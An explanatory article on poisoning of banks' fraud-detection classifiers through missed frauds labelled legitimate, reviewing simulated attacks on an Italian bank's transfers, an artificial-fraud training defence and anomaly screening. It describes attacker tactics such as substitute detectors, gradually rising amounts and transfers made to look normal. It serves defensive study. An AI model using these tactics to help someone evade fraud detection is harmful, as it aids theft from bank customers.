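# Keeping poisoned transactions out of fraud-detection retraining: screening, robust training and human review

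## How does a poisoned transaction get into a fraud detector's training data?

Banks and card issuers use automated systems to detect fraudulent payments. These systems are usually built around a detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each transaction is to be fraud. Engineers train the detector on past transactions labelled "fraud" or "legitimate". They retrain it on newer data, at set intervals or continuously, because customers' habits and criminals' methods change. Researchers call these changes concept drift.

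Retraining keeps a fraud detector current, but it also gives outsiders some influence over the detector, because the newest training examples are payments that the public, including criminals, has just made. Poisoning means placing examples in the training data so that the next model makes errors that help the attacker. The simplest such example is a fraud that the bank failed to notice, which it records as a legitimate payment and then uses to train its next detector.

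### From payment to training example

The fullest public account of the cycle is *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), in which Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs every day. When a customer pays, the system first automatically checks the PIN, card status, balance and spending limit. Hand-written rules then deny requests that look plainly fraudulent, and the system authorises the rest. After authorising a payment, it compares the payment with the customer's history, scores it with further rules and the detector, and sends the most suspicious cases, called alerts, to investigators. An investigator telephones the cardholder and records the answer. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* lists the same layers and adds that some recent systems skip the investigator when the score is very high and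 ask the cardholder directly, for instance by SMS.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) assumes a similar path for bank transfers. The bank stops a transfer that the detector flags and puts the account on hold until it has investigated. Staff do not usually review the transfers that the detector lets through.

The comparison with the customer's past relies on aggregated features. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card fraud detectors, distinguishes these from raw features, which describe a single payment, such as its amount, the card brand and the merchant's country. The system computes aggregated features, such as average weekly spending, from the history of the card or payment terminal. For a bank account, an example would be the sum sent to one payee in 30 days. These features let a detector give a €900 transfer a low score for one customer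 and a high score for another.

Fraud is also very rare. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counts about 1,166,000 fraudulent credit transfers sent from the European Economic Area in 2024, which is 0.002% of all credit transfers, or roughly one in 50,000. For card payments the rate was 0.015%. These figures include only fraud that somebody noticed and reported, so undetected fraud is counted among the legitimate payments. No bank can have people check every payment, so investigators see a small number of high-scoring cases each day, and the labels for everything else have to come from another source.

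Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a detector that ranks the authorised transactions of each day *t* by risk and raises alerts on the *k* riskiest, where *k* is the number that investigators have time to check. The investigators then label the recent transactions on the alerted cards, which form the set *F<sub>t</sub>*. The remaining labels arrive after a delay of δ days (a month, for example), when the whole batch from day *t* − δ, called *D<sub>t−δ</sub>*, enters the training data. In that batch, the payments that customers have disputed are marked as frauds, and the operator treats all the others as "genuine by default". The operator retrains the detector once a day on the latest *F* and *D*.

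For most of the training set, "legitimate" means only that nobody reported the transaction as fraud. If a fraud ranks below the *k*-th place, no investigator calls about it, and if the customer does not read her statement, it enters *D* δ days later labeled legitimate. The investigators' own labels will seldom correct the mistake, because investigators check the transactions that the current detector flags. But when they open a case, they review all the recent transactions on that card, so a single alert can expose earlier frauds that the detector missed.

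### What one missed fraud changes

Suppose a customer has made nine transfers in the past 30 days, averaging €100. Someone who has stolen her login sends €400 to an account she has never paid, at an hour when she often does her banking. The payee is new and the amount is four times her average, but the same is true of many legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat or the purchase of a second-hand bicycle, so the payment's fraud score stays below the alert threshold. She does not notice the transfer, so a month later it is in the training data, labeled as a legitimate payment to a new payee for four times her average.

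At the next retraining, the mislabelled row pulls the model slightly towards low scores for similar payments, by an amount that depends on the method. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, with 100 trees. To keep legitimate payments from outnumbering the frauds, they trained each tree on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of legitimate payments. Frauds made up about 0.2% of their transactions, so any one row labelled legitimate had about a 1 in 500 chance of entering a given tree and about an 18% chance of entering at least one of the 100. A single missed fraud therefore usually has no effect on a given retraining. With ten similar missed frauds, the chance that at least one enters a tree rises to about 86%, and a row that does enter has as much weight in that tree as a confirmed fraud.

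The same transfer also changes the detector's inputs, without any retraining. The customer has now made ten transfers averaging €130, so a second theft would have to reach €520 to be four times her average. The payee is also no longer new. These inputs can change almost at once, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that operators often compute aggregated features offline in advance, in which case the change takes effect at the next update.

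These two effects need different repairs. The change in history affects one customer, requires no label, and fades once the payment drops out of the 30-day window. The change in the model happens only after the payment is labelled and the detector is retrained, but it can then affect any customer whose payments resemble the mislabelled row, for as long as that row stays in the training data. A bank that finds the fraud therefore has to correct the victim's averages and also delete the row, so that the next detector doesn't fit the error. In experiments, the money an attacker extracts over several weeks reflects both effects, and researchers can't separate them unless they also run the attack against a detector that they never retrain.

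### What the attacker is after

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion by timing. A poisoning attack happens while the model is in training. An evasion attack happens after deployment, when the attacker shapes an input so that the model misclassifies it. Paladini and colleagues point out that this distinction, though valid in principle, blurs in practice for fraud because one payment can be both. Because the €400 transfer evaded the current detector, it became poisoned training data for the next one.

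The bank's situation is an awkward fit for "clean-label poisoning", a category that much of the research literature relies on. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the adversary supplies training examples but doesn't control their labels, as when attackers submit files that anti-virus tools then label. A fraudster is in the same position because the bank assigns the labels. But the fraudster still benefits from a false label when the detector misses a fraud and the bank treats the undisputed transaction as legitimate.

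Attackers may also differ in how much damage they want. General poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on all kinds of input, while targeted poisoning changes its output only for a few chosen cases. General damage is of little use to a thief because, as NIST observes, it usually shows up in the standard performance figures, and a bank that sees its detector failing will presumably replace it. Targeted damage also seems to take less poison. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* compared the two on a small artificial set of shop orders. Forcing errors on chosen orders took 21 planted examples against one simple model and 12 against another. The general attack used 100 against each and cut accuracy from 91.5% to 56% in the first model and from 95% to 81.5% in the second. The data were invented and the planted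 points were computed for maximum effect, so the counts can't be applied to a real bank, but it is plausible that targeted attacks need fewer planted examples.

### Ways in, and their limits

The most obvious way in is to make payments. Paladini and colleagues describe what an attacker controls after taking over a customer's online banking. He chooses the amount and timing of each transfer and how many to send. His choice of destination is limited, because the money has to end up somewhere he can collect it. He does not choose the label or the aggregated features, which the bank computes from the account's whole history. As the example showed, his transfers can nudge these features, but he cannot set them to the values he wants, and he needs to have watched the victim's past payments to know their current values.

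*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes further obstacles for the attacker. Every stolen card costs money. Neither customers nor criminals can see some of the features, such as the number of recent frauds at a given terminal. Feedback also comes late. Even if a payment goes through today, the card may be blocked tomorrow after an investigator reviews the payment, so the attacker cannot be sure what he has learned about the detector.

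They go further and doubt that poisoning is practical in this field at all. Banks do not put their training data online, and the researchers argue that production systems handle so many transactions that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to change the model. One of the four authors works at the payments company Worldline, so this is not a purely academic view. But they qualify it later in the paper by noting that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate weight.

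The large volume of genuine transactions seems to protect a detector well against general damage but much less well against targeted damage. At the European rate, a bank that handles ten million transfers a month would know of about 200 frauds among them. Twenty missed frauds of a single pattern are a negligible share of the ten million transfers, but they equal a tenth of the known frauds in number. Their effect depends on how many genuine payments resemble them. If they look just like customers' everyday transfers, thousands of genuine payments outweigh them and they change almost nothing. At amounts somewhat above a customer's usual range, genuine payments are sparser, so each mislabelled fraud has more influence. An attacker who gradually raises the amounts is exploiting this sparser data, and Paladini's group at the Politecnico di Milano tested an attack of this kind.

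An attacker can also poison the training data by getting transactions mislabelled. Help Net Security describes how this could work in a web shop that treats unpaid orders as fraud. The attacker pays late or talks to customer support, and the order is relabelled as legitimate. The banking equivalents would be telling the bank that a fraudulent transfer was genuine, which teaches the detector to pass fraud, and reporting a genuine payment as fraud, which pushes it towards false alarms. False reports of fraud are laborious because each one goes through an administrative procedure, and they also leave a name on file. Paladini and colleagues exclude this route by assuming that the attacker cannot influence labels.

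That assumption is reasonable for a thief using stolen credentials, but less so for scams in which the criminal persuades the customer to make the payment herself. According to the EBA and ECB, manipulation of the payer accounted for 71% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2024. A customer who believes she is paying her builder may well confirm the payment when the bank calls or texts. The bank then records the payment as confirmed legitimate, a label that is just as wrong as one inferred from silence but looks better supported.

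The last route is to tamper with the data store. An insider, or an intruder with write access, could alter amounts, histories and labels directly, and none of the limits on an outsider would apply. Ordinary computer security, such as access controls and logs, protects against this. NIST also mentions mechanisms that attest to a dataset's origin and integrity, which a bank can use to establish that nobody has altered a row since it was stored. These mechanisms would not catch the €400 transfer, because the bank recorded it accurately but misinterpreted it.

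### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented attempts come from spam filtering. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that Google regularly saw the more advanced spammer groups mark large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter, with at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether any of them worked. This evidence applies less directly to banking, because Gmail's attackers supplied false labels through a button that any account holder can press thousands of times, and bank customers have no equally easy way to do this.

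Other supposed cases provide less evidence of real attacks than they first appear to. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2016 manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was a real incident. It also cites the "manipulation of commercial spam filters", but this refers to a research demonstration by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008). They showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could damage the general performance of a filter called SpamBayes enough to make it useless, but no one's mail was at risk in the experiment. The newest survey of the financial field, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks into seventeen subtypes, one of which includes gradual manipulation of a retrained credit or fraud model. The survey also catalogues research papers, so its length doesn't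 show how often such attacks occur.

A search found no confirmed public case of poisoning against a bank's fraud detector, but this is weak evidence that there have been none. Lunghi and colleagues complain that confidentiality hampers the sharing even of research results on fraud, and a bank that discovers a missed fraud has little reason to record separately that the payment had also gone into a training set. The harm also doesn't depend on intent, because a thief who only wants the money leaves behind the same mislabelled row as one who planned to poison the training data.

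## What happened when poisoning was tried against detectors trained on a bank's transfers?

The evidence on what poisoning could cost a bank comes from simulations, because there is no confirmed attack to study. Paladini and colleagues ran the most detailed simulation, using transfers from an Italian bank. They attacked six detectors that had no special protection, then repeated the attacks with defences in place, testing their own and two existing ones. Their defence substantially reduced the amount stolen for five of the six detectors, and in some settings reduced it to nothing. Anomaly screening, which removes training examples that look unlike the rest, made no consistent difference. It is less clear how much of the loss came from poisoning, because they never ran the attack against a detector that they did not retrain.

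### The simulated bank

The main dataset holds 475,767 transfers made by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. Experts had checked the legitimate ones by hand. The bank also supplied 627 real frauds, which the researchers considered too few, so they generated about 4,200 more. Some imitate a thief who logs in from his own device with stolen credentials, and others imitate malware that redirects a payment the customer is making. This raised the share of fraud from 0.13% to about 1%, and nearly nine in ten of the frauds were artificial.

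The researchers computed 174 features from each transfer and the customer's history, then selected a subset for each of six detectors. Two of them, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Another two were a small neural network and a random forest of 40 decision trees. The fifth, XGBoost, also uses decision trees, but builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The sixth, the active-learning detector, combined the random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal inputs. Inputs it reproduces badly are flagged as suspicious.

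The researchers tuned the detectors on a score that weighted one missed fraud as heavily as about 97 false alarms, so the detectors flagged transfers readily. Their recall, the share of frauds caught, was 90% to 94% on ordinary frauds. Their false-positive rate, the share of legitimate transfers flagged, ranged from 4.4% for the SVM to 9.4% for the active-learning detector. Even 4.4% is about one legitimate transfer in 23, probably far more than a bank's investigators could follow up.

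During the simulated attack, which covered the last two months of the data, the researchers retrained the detectors every week or every two weeks. They weighted each transfer by e<sup>−t/4380</sup>, where t is its age in hours, so a four-month-old transfer counted about half as much as a new one.

The simulated thief controlled the accounts of 30 randomly chosen customers. He trained a substitute detector, used it to predict which transfers the bank would let through, and sent only those. If the bank's detector flagged one, the bank froze that account and the attack on that customer ended. Otherwise the transfer entered the next training set as legitimate, and the thief then tried larger sums.

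Paladini and colleagues gave the thief three levels of knowledge. With no knowledge, he had only some of the victims' past payments. With partial knowledge, he also knew the detector's features and its retraining schedule, and with full knowledge he had an exact copy of the detector and its data. The label "no knowledge" understates what the thief had, since even this thief trained his substitute detector on 588,211 transfers from the same bank, recorded in 2012 and 2013. The researchers concede that such data would be hard for a thief to get.

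### Losses without a defence

The researchers tried three attack strategies, which differ in how quickly the thief raises his demands, and averaged three simulations of each. Retraining every week and every two weeks gave similar results overall, so the researchers mainly reported the two-week figures, which are used below.

With no knowledge or partial knowledge, the thief took between €41,995 (from a bank using the random forest) and €388,342 (from one using logistic regression). The detectors eventually caught him on 53% to 91% of the victims' accounts, but often late, with the median time to detection ranging from under three days to 16 days. With full knowledge, he took between €213,026 and €1,029,231, and no detector caught him, because he had an exact copy of the detector and could test every transfer beforehand and send only those that passed.

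Attackers with partial knowledge did not consistently do better than those with none, although the random forest did lose more when they had partial knowledge. A bank therefore gains little by keeping its list of features secret, at least from a thief who already has a large sample of its transfers.

The largest loss works out at about €34,000 per victim in two months. Many customers would notice a loss that size, but in the simulation nobody does, so only the detector can stop an attack. The dataset's listed attributes also don't include account balances. The euro figures are best read as what a thief could take if the detector were the only safeguard, and they are more useful for comparing detectors and defences than for forecasting losses.

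Very few transfers were needed to do this damage. The researchers report a "poisoning rate", the number of frauds that slipped into the bank's data divided by all transfers, but the printed values need converting. A typical entry, 135.20% in a row marked 10<sup>−4</sup>, most likely means 0.01352%, or about 64 transfers per simulation. Converted this way, the entries correspond to whole numbers of transfers over the three simulations (193 in this case), as they should. Biarese, in *AdvBench*, a 2022–23 thesis from the same university, also describes the measure as a percentage multiplied by 10,000.

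On this reading, the thief got 55 to 114 transfers into the data with limited knowledge and 99 to 203 with full knowledge. The highest figure is about one row in 2,300. The mislabelled rows equal 1% to 4% of the roughly 4,800 labelled frauds in the experiment, but 9% to 32% of the 627 real ones. A bank that trained only on its own confirmed frauds might therefore be more exposed to this many mislabelled rows than the simulated bank was.

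The detectors with the highest false-positive rates had the smallest losses. The rates were 9.4% for the active-learning detector, 7.3% for the random forest, 5.0% for XGBoost, 4.9% for logistic regression, 4.6% for the neural network and 4.4% for the SVM. Average losses to a thief with no knowledge rose in the same order, from about €53,000 to €291,000. This pattern suggests that much of a detector's apparent resistance to the attack may come simply from flagging more transactions overall, although six detectors are a small sample and the last four have nearly equal false-positive rates.

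### Training on artificial frauds

The defence that Paladini and colleagues propose tries to show the detector the thief's transfers before the thief sends them. It starts from a trusted set, a body of transactions whose labels somebody has checked and which the attacker could not influence. Here, that is the training data from before the attack. At each retraining the bank then does the following:

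1. It trains a preliminary model in the usual way, including any artificial frauds left over from earlier rounds.
2. It picks real, legitimate transfers at random from those made since the last retraining, and turns them into artificial frauds. It keeps the amount and the time, which a careful thief would match to the customer's habits, and replaces details such as the payee's account, the internet connection and the session. It then recomputes the aggregated features from the customer's history.
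3. It scores the altered transfers with the preliminary model and discards those that the model already recognises as fraud. The rest replace the original transfers in the training data, with the label "fraud".
4. It trains the final model on this altered dataset, with the same settings as before.

In one of the researchers' examples, a customer transferred €3,100 to an Italian account on an October evening in 2014. The artificial version keeps the customer, amount and time, but the transfer is made from a different network and goes to a Spanish account. If the preliminary model scores this version as legitimate, the bank has found a gap that a thief could use, and it trains on the example to close it.

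Some of the artificial frauds imitate a thief who returns to the same victim. To create these, the bank picks another transfer by a customer it has already used for an artificial fraud. For each detail it replaces, it either reuses the earlier fake value or draws a new one, with equal probability. As the detector improves, fewer altered transfers get past the preliminary model, so finding usable examples takes longer each round.

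This defence limits poisoning by letting fewer frauds through. It does not clean the training data, so a real fraud that gets past the final model still enters the next training set labelled as legitimate.

### Results by detector

Paladini and colleagues compared their defence with two anomaly screening methods, one based on the distance to neighbouring examples and the other on an autoencoder. They also tested standard adversarial training, a method from image recognition. It shifts the features of training examples slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains on the shifted versions with their correct labels. The version they used depends on gradients, so they applied it only to the neural network.

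The table gives losses in thousands of euros, averaged over the three attack strategies. The undefended averages come from the separate results for each strategy.

| Detector | No knowledge: undefended | Artificial frauds | Neighbour screen | Autoencoder screen | Full knowledge: undefended | Artificial frauds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 56 | 62 | 274 | 207 |
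| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 68 | 80 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 243 | 178 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 250 | 289 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 297 | 228 | 502 | 326 |
| SVM | 291 | 25 | 322 | 236 | 920 | 247 |

Artificial frauds nearly eliminated the losses to a thief with no knowledge for XGBoost and the random forest, and cut them by 91% for the SVM. Losses with the neural network were still more than €100,000. When the thief had partial knowledge, losses fell by between 56% for the active-learning detector and 100% for XGBoost. A thief with full knowledge still took substantial sums from every detector, but between 24% and 76% less than before.

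These figures don't always match the study's introduction, which reports that the defence reduced losses by 31.89% to 95.55% when the attacker had limited knowledge. In the detailed results, 31.89% is an increase in the thief's takings, from €46,622 to €61,491, for the most cautious strategy against the active-learning detector. Several reductions also exceed 95.55%, and five reach 100%.

As the researchers had expected, anomaly screening failed because the thief imitates his victims, which makes his transfers inliers, examples within the normal range of the data. Across both screens, all six detectors and all three levels of knowledge, the change in average losses ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. Paladini and colleagues attribute these swings mostly to the random choice of victims. With standard adversarial training, the neural network's losses rose 13% with no knowledge, fell 4% with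 partial knowledge and fell 6% with full knowledge. This training uses small shifts in numerical features, which probably look little like the transfers a thief sends.

If the screens had no effect, the swings also show roughly how noisy the experiment was, and a change of 30% or 40% could come solely from which victims were drawn. The 35% reduction for the neural network against a fully informed thief is therefore doubtful, but the reductions of 90% and more for XGBoost, the random forest and the SVM are far too large to explain this way.

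The active-learning detector benefited least from the defence. Its average losses fell by 56% when the attacker had partial knowledge, but by only 6% with no knowledge and 24% with full knowledge, both well within the noise. Under weekly retraining, losses in some settings rose by as much as 38.7%. When the attacker had no knowledge, the defence cut the number of frauds that got through from about 70 to 30, but the average theft rose from roughly €760 to €1,660. Paladini and colleagues don't explain why this detector responded so differently from the random forest it contains. They do report that with more artificial fraud it caught fewer ordinary frauds as well as raising fewer false alarms, which the random forest did not.

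### Extra alarms and an unadapted thief

The defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A detector that had wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate transfers would now flag between 5.7% and 9.1%. This is probably because an honest customer's transfer to a new payee from a new phone looks much like one of the artificial frauds.

A bank can also get more alarms by lowering the score at which it flags a transfer. Since the more suspicious detectors had smaller losses even without a defence, some of the improvement might come from the extra alarms alone. The researchers did not compare their defence with an ordinary detector set to the same false-positive rate. The results for XGBoost suggest that the artificial frauds also help. Even if the defence raised its false positives by the full 83%, XGBoost would have flagged about 9.2% of legitimate transfers, slightly fewer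 than the undefended active-learning detector. Yet losses to a thief with no knowledge were about €1,300 with XGBoost, compared with about €53,000 with the active-learning detector. This comparison is only suggestive because the two detectors use different algorithms.

The way the researchers tuned the defence also favours it. They chose what share of the fraud examples should be artificial, from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for SVM, by measuring how well each version recognised transfers from their own full-knowledge attacks. They ruled out any version that more than doubled the false positives, then tested the chosen versions against the same kind of attack. A bank wouldn't have a sample of its future attacker's transfers to tune on.

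The thief also did not adapt to the defence. With full knowledge he could consult an exact copy of the defended detector, but he composed his transfers by the same rules as before. When the copy rejected a transfer, he lowered the amount until it passed, or gave up if the amount became too small to be worth stealing. Paladini and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, to future work. Such attacks are generally the most likely to reveal a defence's weaknesses, so the full-knowledge column of the table is not necessarily the worst case.

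The artificial frauds also represent only one of the two fraud schemes in the data, in which a thief logs in from his own device. The researchers chose this scheme for simplicity. In the other, malware redirects a payment on the customer's own computer, so the connection and session are genuine and the detector loses several of the clues it learned from the artificial frauds. The experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against that scheme.

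### Poisoning or repeated evasion?

When the thief had limited knowledge, the defence raised the share of victims' accounts on which the detector caught him to between 76% and 100%, and cut the median time to detection to between two and five days. It worked best against his first attempt and less well against transfers that followed a successful first fraud. The researchers suggest generating artificial follow-up frauds with larger amounts, because their artificial frauds keep to the customer's usual amounts while the thief's grow.

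They take the weaker protection after the first fraud as a sign that the detector has by then been poisoned and become accustomed to the thief's behaviour. Their most striking example is the defended SVM under the boldest attack strategy with partial knowledge, where the sum stolen grew by an average of 256% a week, compared with 83% for the undefended SVM. But the defended detector had caught the thief on nearly 96% of the accounts, so on average he escaped detection on only one or two of the 30. Growth rates based on so few victims, and probably starting from small sums, are weak evidence of what the detector has learned. Total losses in this setting still fell by 68%.

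The undefended results have a similar problem. Weekly takings grew by 21% to 128% on average when the thief had limited knowledge, but retraining on mislabelled frauds is only one possible reason. The thief follows rules that have him ask for more at each round, so his takings would grow against any detector that kept letting him through. His payments also change the victim's history, as the €400 transfer did in the earlier example. Many of the selected features concern earlier payments to the same payee, so this change alone could make the next transfer look safer, even if the detector had not been retrained on the mislabelled frauds.

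A clean test would run the same attack against three versions of a detector:

- one that the researchers train once and then leave frozen, while the customers' histories continue to update
- one that they retrain on the new transfers with every fraud correctly labelled
- one that they retrain on the labels a bank would really have, missed frauds included

The difference in losses between the last two would be the harm from poisoned labels. The frozen detector would show what the thief can achieve by evasion and by changing the customer's history, though ordinary concept drift would also make it less accurate. Since the researchers know which transfers are frauds, none of this requires new data. Paladini and colleagues did not run the first two versions. Biarese notes that his software can measure evasion alone by stopping at the first retraining, but he reports only full poisoning runs. A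 run stopped there would cover only the first two weeks, so it could not replace a detector frozen for two months.

Without such a control, the retraining schedule provides some indirect evidence. If poisoned labels drove the losses, a bank that retrained more often might lose more, since the bad examples would take effect sooner. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and two-weekly retraining for most detectors. The clearest exception was the neural network facing a fully informed thief, where losses were €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 with two-weekly retraining.

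In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a 2021–22 thesis on transfers from the same bank, Ventura found a much bigger effect in one setting and almost none in another. He tested eight detectors with 15 victims. When the thief had full knowledge and sent money to Italian accounts, losses were four to six times as high with weekly retraining as with retraining every two weeks. Ventura attributes this to the faster pace of the attack. His informed thief follows the bank's schedule, so weekly retraining gives him twice as many rounds to raise the amounts.

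The thief with no knowledge, by contrast, follows a weekly schedule whatever the bank does. Against this thief, losses on transfers to Italian accounts differed by no more than about 16% between the two retraining schedules, and by less than 5% for half of the detectors. Retraining twice as often made little difference when the thief's pace stayed the same, which suggests that the thief's escalation, rather than the detector's retraining, was the main reason for the big gap in the full-knowledge results. These results do not show that poisoned labels are harmless, because all these detectors retrained on them within two weeks.

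If most of the loss comes from repeated evasion, a bank will gain more from better detection at the moment of payment than from cleaning its training data. If poisoned labels contribute much of the loss, the bank also needs to find and correct them, because a thief's earlier successful frauds stay in the training set even after he is blocked. The published experiments support better detection but leave the value of correcting labels largely unmeasured.

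### Later tests on the same bank's data

The follow-up theses show that the results depend strongly on how researchers build the detectors. In the 2023 study, the random forest was one of the two safest choices, losing between €41,995 and €65,107 to a thief with no knowledge. Biarese ran what he calls Monti's attack, after that study's second author, on the same bank's 2014–15 transfers. His random forest lost between €3.0 million and €3.8 million, more than 50 times as much. But his neural network lost only €139,000 to €217,000, somewhat less than in the 2023 study.

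Part of the explanation is probably that Biarese selected his detectors by F1, a score that balances recall against precision (the share of alerts that are really fraud). F1 penalises false alarms far more than the 2023 score does, so a random forest tuned this way tends to flag fewer doubtful transfers. Between 86% and 94% of the frauds sent to it got through, compared with 49% to 62% in the earlier study. The thief's substitute detector was also much more permissive, so the thief sent a far larger share of the transfers he composed. Because both changed at once, the separate effect of each is unknown. Still, the reversal shows that the 2023 results are not good grounds for recommending a random forest.

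Biarese compared this attack with eight other algorithms, most of them borrowed from research on images. Those that used only the substitute detector's output usually stole more from the tree-based detectors than those that used its gradients. When the attacker knew nothing about the target, the gradient-based attacks generally stole less, but almost everything they sent to the random forest went undetected. A defence that works well against one attack may therefore do worse against another. Biarese did not report results for the artificial-fraud defence against any of the nine attacks.

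Ventura's results suggest that a detector's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its losses under poisoning. His active-learning detector was the most accurate of the eight on his main score, which gives extra weight to missed frauds, and it flagged under 1% of legitimate transfers. Yet when the attacker had full knowledge and the detector was retrained weekly, it lost €10.6 million on transfers to Italian accounts, the second-highest loss. The SVM was the least accurate and flagged nearly 18% of legitimate transfers, but it lost the least, €5.6 million. This fits the earlier pattern in which detectors that flagged more transfers lost less. Logistic regression was an exception, with the second-highest false-positive rate in his tests, 2.1%, and the largest loss.

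These sums also show that the simulations put little limit on how much the thief can take. Ventura's detection rates imply that 11 of the 15 victims were in the group sending money to Italian accounts, so the €11.3 million taken under logistic regression is about €1 million per customer in eight weeks. Losses on transfers to foreign accounts were far smaller, at most about €519,000 when the attacker had full knowledge, because the detectors rated such payments as more suspicious from the start.

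The artificial-fraud defence also relies on a thief being unable to match the payee and connection details, but Ventura's thief could influence these to some extent. Ventura tested only attacks, so his work doesn't show whether the defence would still work. Researchers at the Politecnico continued into 2026 with further attack algorithms, including tests on detectors that had some protection. The defences reduced the losses but didn't stop them, and attacks that brought in more money tended to be easier to detect.

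All three studies come from the same university and use data from the same bank. Biarese lists five earlier works that used the same two datasets, whose newest transfers date from February 2015. Paladini and colleagues note that their thief and their bank learned from data with similar distributions, and suggest repeating the experiment with data that differ. Trying the defence on a second bank's transfers, with real frauds and customers who sometimes notice a theft, would be a much harder test than running another algorithm on the first bank's.

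## Can anomaly screening remove poisoned transactions before retraining?

Anomaly screening works well against poisoned transactions that look unusual, but poorly against those made to look normal. In experiments it has undone most or all of the damage from planted examples that lay far from the genuine data. When researchers kept the planted examples within the normal range, models trained on the screened data still made many more errors. Missed frauds are usually hard to screen out too, because they looked normal enough to get past the fraud detector. The two screens tried on the Italian bank's transfers made no consistent difference.

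### How a screen works

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe a procedure that most screens follow:

1. Fit a scoring rule to the training data, so that a high score means an unusual row.
2. Choose a threshold for each label, for example the score that the most unusual 5% of rows exceed.
3. Drop every row above its threshold.
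4. Train the model on the rest.

They tested five scoring rules. In the table, x is a row's list of features, y is its label, μ<sub>y</sub> is the centre (the average of all rows with that label), and ‖ ‖ means length.

| Screen | Score | Rows with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖x − μ<sub>y</sub>‖ | Far from the average row with the same label |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ<sub>fraud</sub> − μ<sub>legit</sub>) · (x − μ<sub>y</sub>) | Far from their centre along the line joining the two centres |
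| Training loss | ℓ(θ; x, y), where θ is a model trained on all the rows | Labels that disagree with the model's output |
| Subspace | ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where V holds the few main directions of the data | Unusual combinations of features |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its k-th nearest row | Isolated rows |

The slab rule uses only each row's position along one line, on the theory that this direction is the one that matters for telling the classes apart. The subspace rule is based on the assumption that genuine features vary together in a few regular ways, so a row that breaks the pattern is suspect. Koh and colleagues set k to 5 for the nearest-neighbour rule.

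### A crude poison and an inlier

Suppose a bank describes each transfer by two numbers, the amount divided by the customer's average and the number of transfers she has made that day. Legitimate transfers are centred at (1, 1) and confirmed frauds at (5, 4). The bank sets the distance threshold for legitimate rows at 4, because 95% of the legitimate transfers it has checked lie within 4 of their centre.

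Suppose a thief makes a crude transfer of 13 times the customer's average, the tenth transfer of the day. If it enters the training data labelled as legitimate, it lies at (13, 10), a distance of √(12² + 9²) = 15 from the legitimate centre, and the screen drops it. The €400 theft described earlier was four times the victim's average. If it was her only transfer that day, it lies at (4, 1), a distance of 3, and the screen keeps it. The slab rule gives the same result. The line between the centres runs in the direction (4, 3), so the crude transfer scores 4 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 75 and the theft scores 4 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 12. A slab threshold of 20, which corresponds to a distance of 4 along the line, drops the crude transfer and keeps the theft.

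Lowering the distance threshold to 2.5 would catch the theft, but it would also remove every honest flat deposit with the same two values. The next detector would then have no examples of large, honest, one-off payments and would presumably raise more false alarms about them. More features might separate the theft from the deposits, but if the bank had features that did so reliably, the detector could have used them when the payment was made.

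Screening out rows with high training loss tends to miss the frauds that the detector itself missed. For a detector that outputs a probability of fraud p, the usual loss on a row labelled legitimate is −ln(1 − p). A payment with p = 0.95 has a loss of 3.0, but the bank would have stopped that payment on the day. A missed fraud enters the training set labelled legitimate because the detector gave it a low probability, perhaps 0.10, so its loss is only 0.11. Rescoring old rows with a newer model helps only if that model has learned the pattern from frauds confirmed since.

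### Fitting the screen on a trusted set

In the procedure above, the bank fits the scoring rule to the same rows it is checking, so the poison can alter the screen. If three of every 100 rows labelled legitimate are copies of the crude transfer, the legitimate centre moves only from (1, 1) to (1.36, 1.27), and the copies are still more than 14 away from it. The nearest-neighbour rule is much easier to defeat. When k is 5, six copies are enough, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. If the bank measures distances only to rows in a trusted set, the copies no longer count as one another's neighbours, and the screen drops them all.

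Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested anomaly screening in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They split a trusted dataset by label, fitted an outlier detector to each part, and set each detector's threshold at a percentile of its scores on the trusted data. A 99th-percentile threshold should keep about 99% of genuine rows.

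A linear spam filter trained on unpoisoned emails misclassified 11.2% of test messages. Adding poison equal to 20% of the training set raised this to 19.5%. Four of the five outlier detectors lowered it to between 11.1% and 12.0%, and the fifth to just under 14%. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best screens cut it to about 7%. When there was no poison, screening at the 99th percentile changed the error by less than half a percentage point on either dataset.

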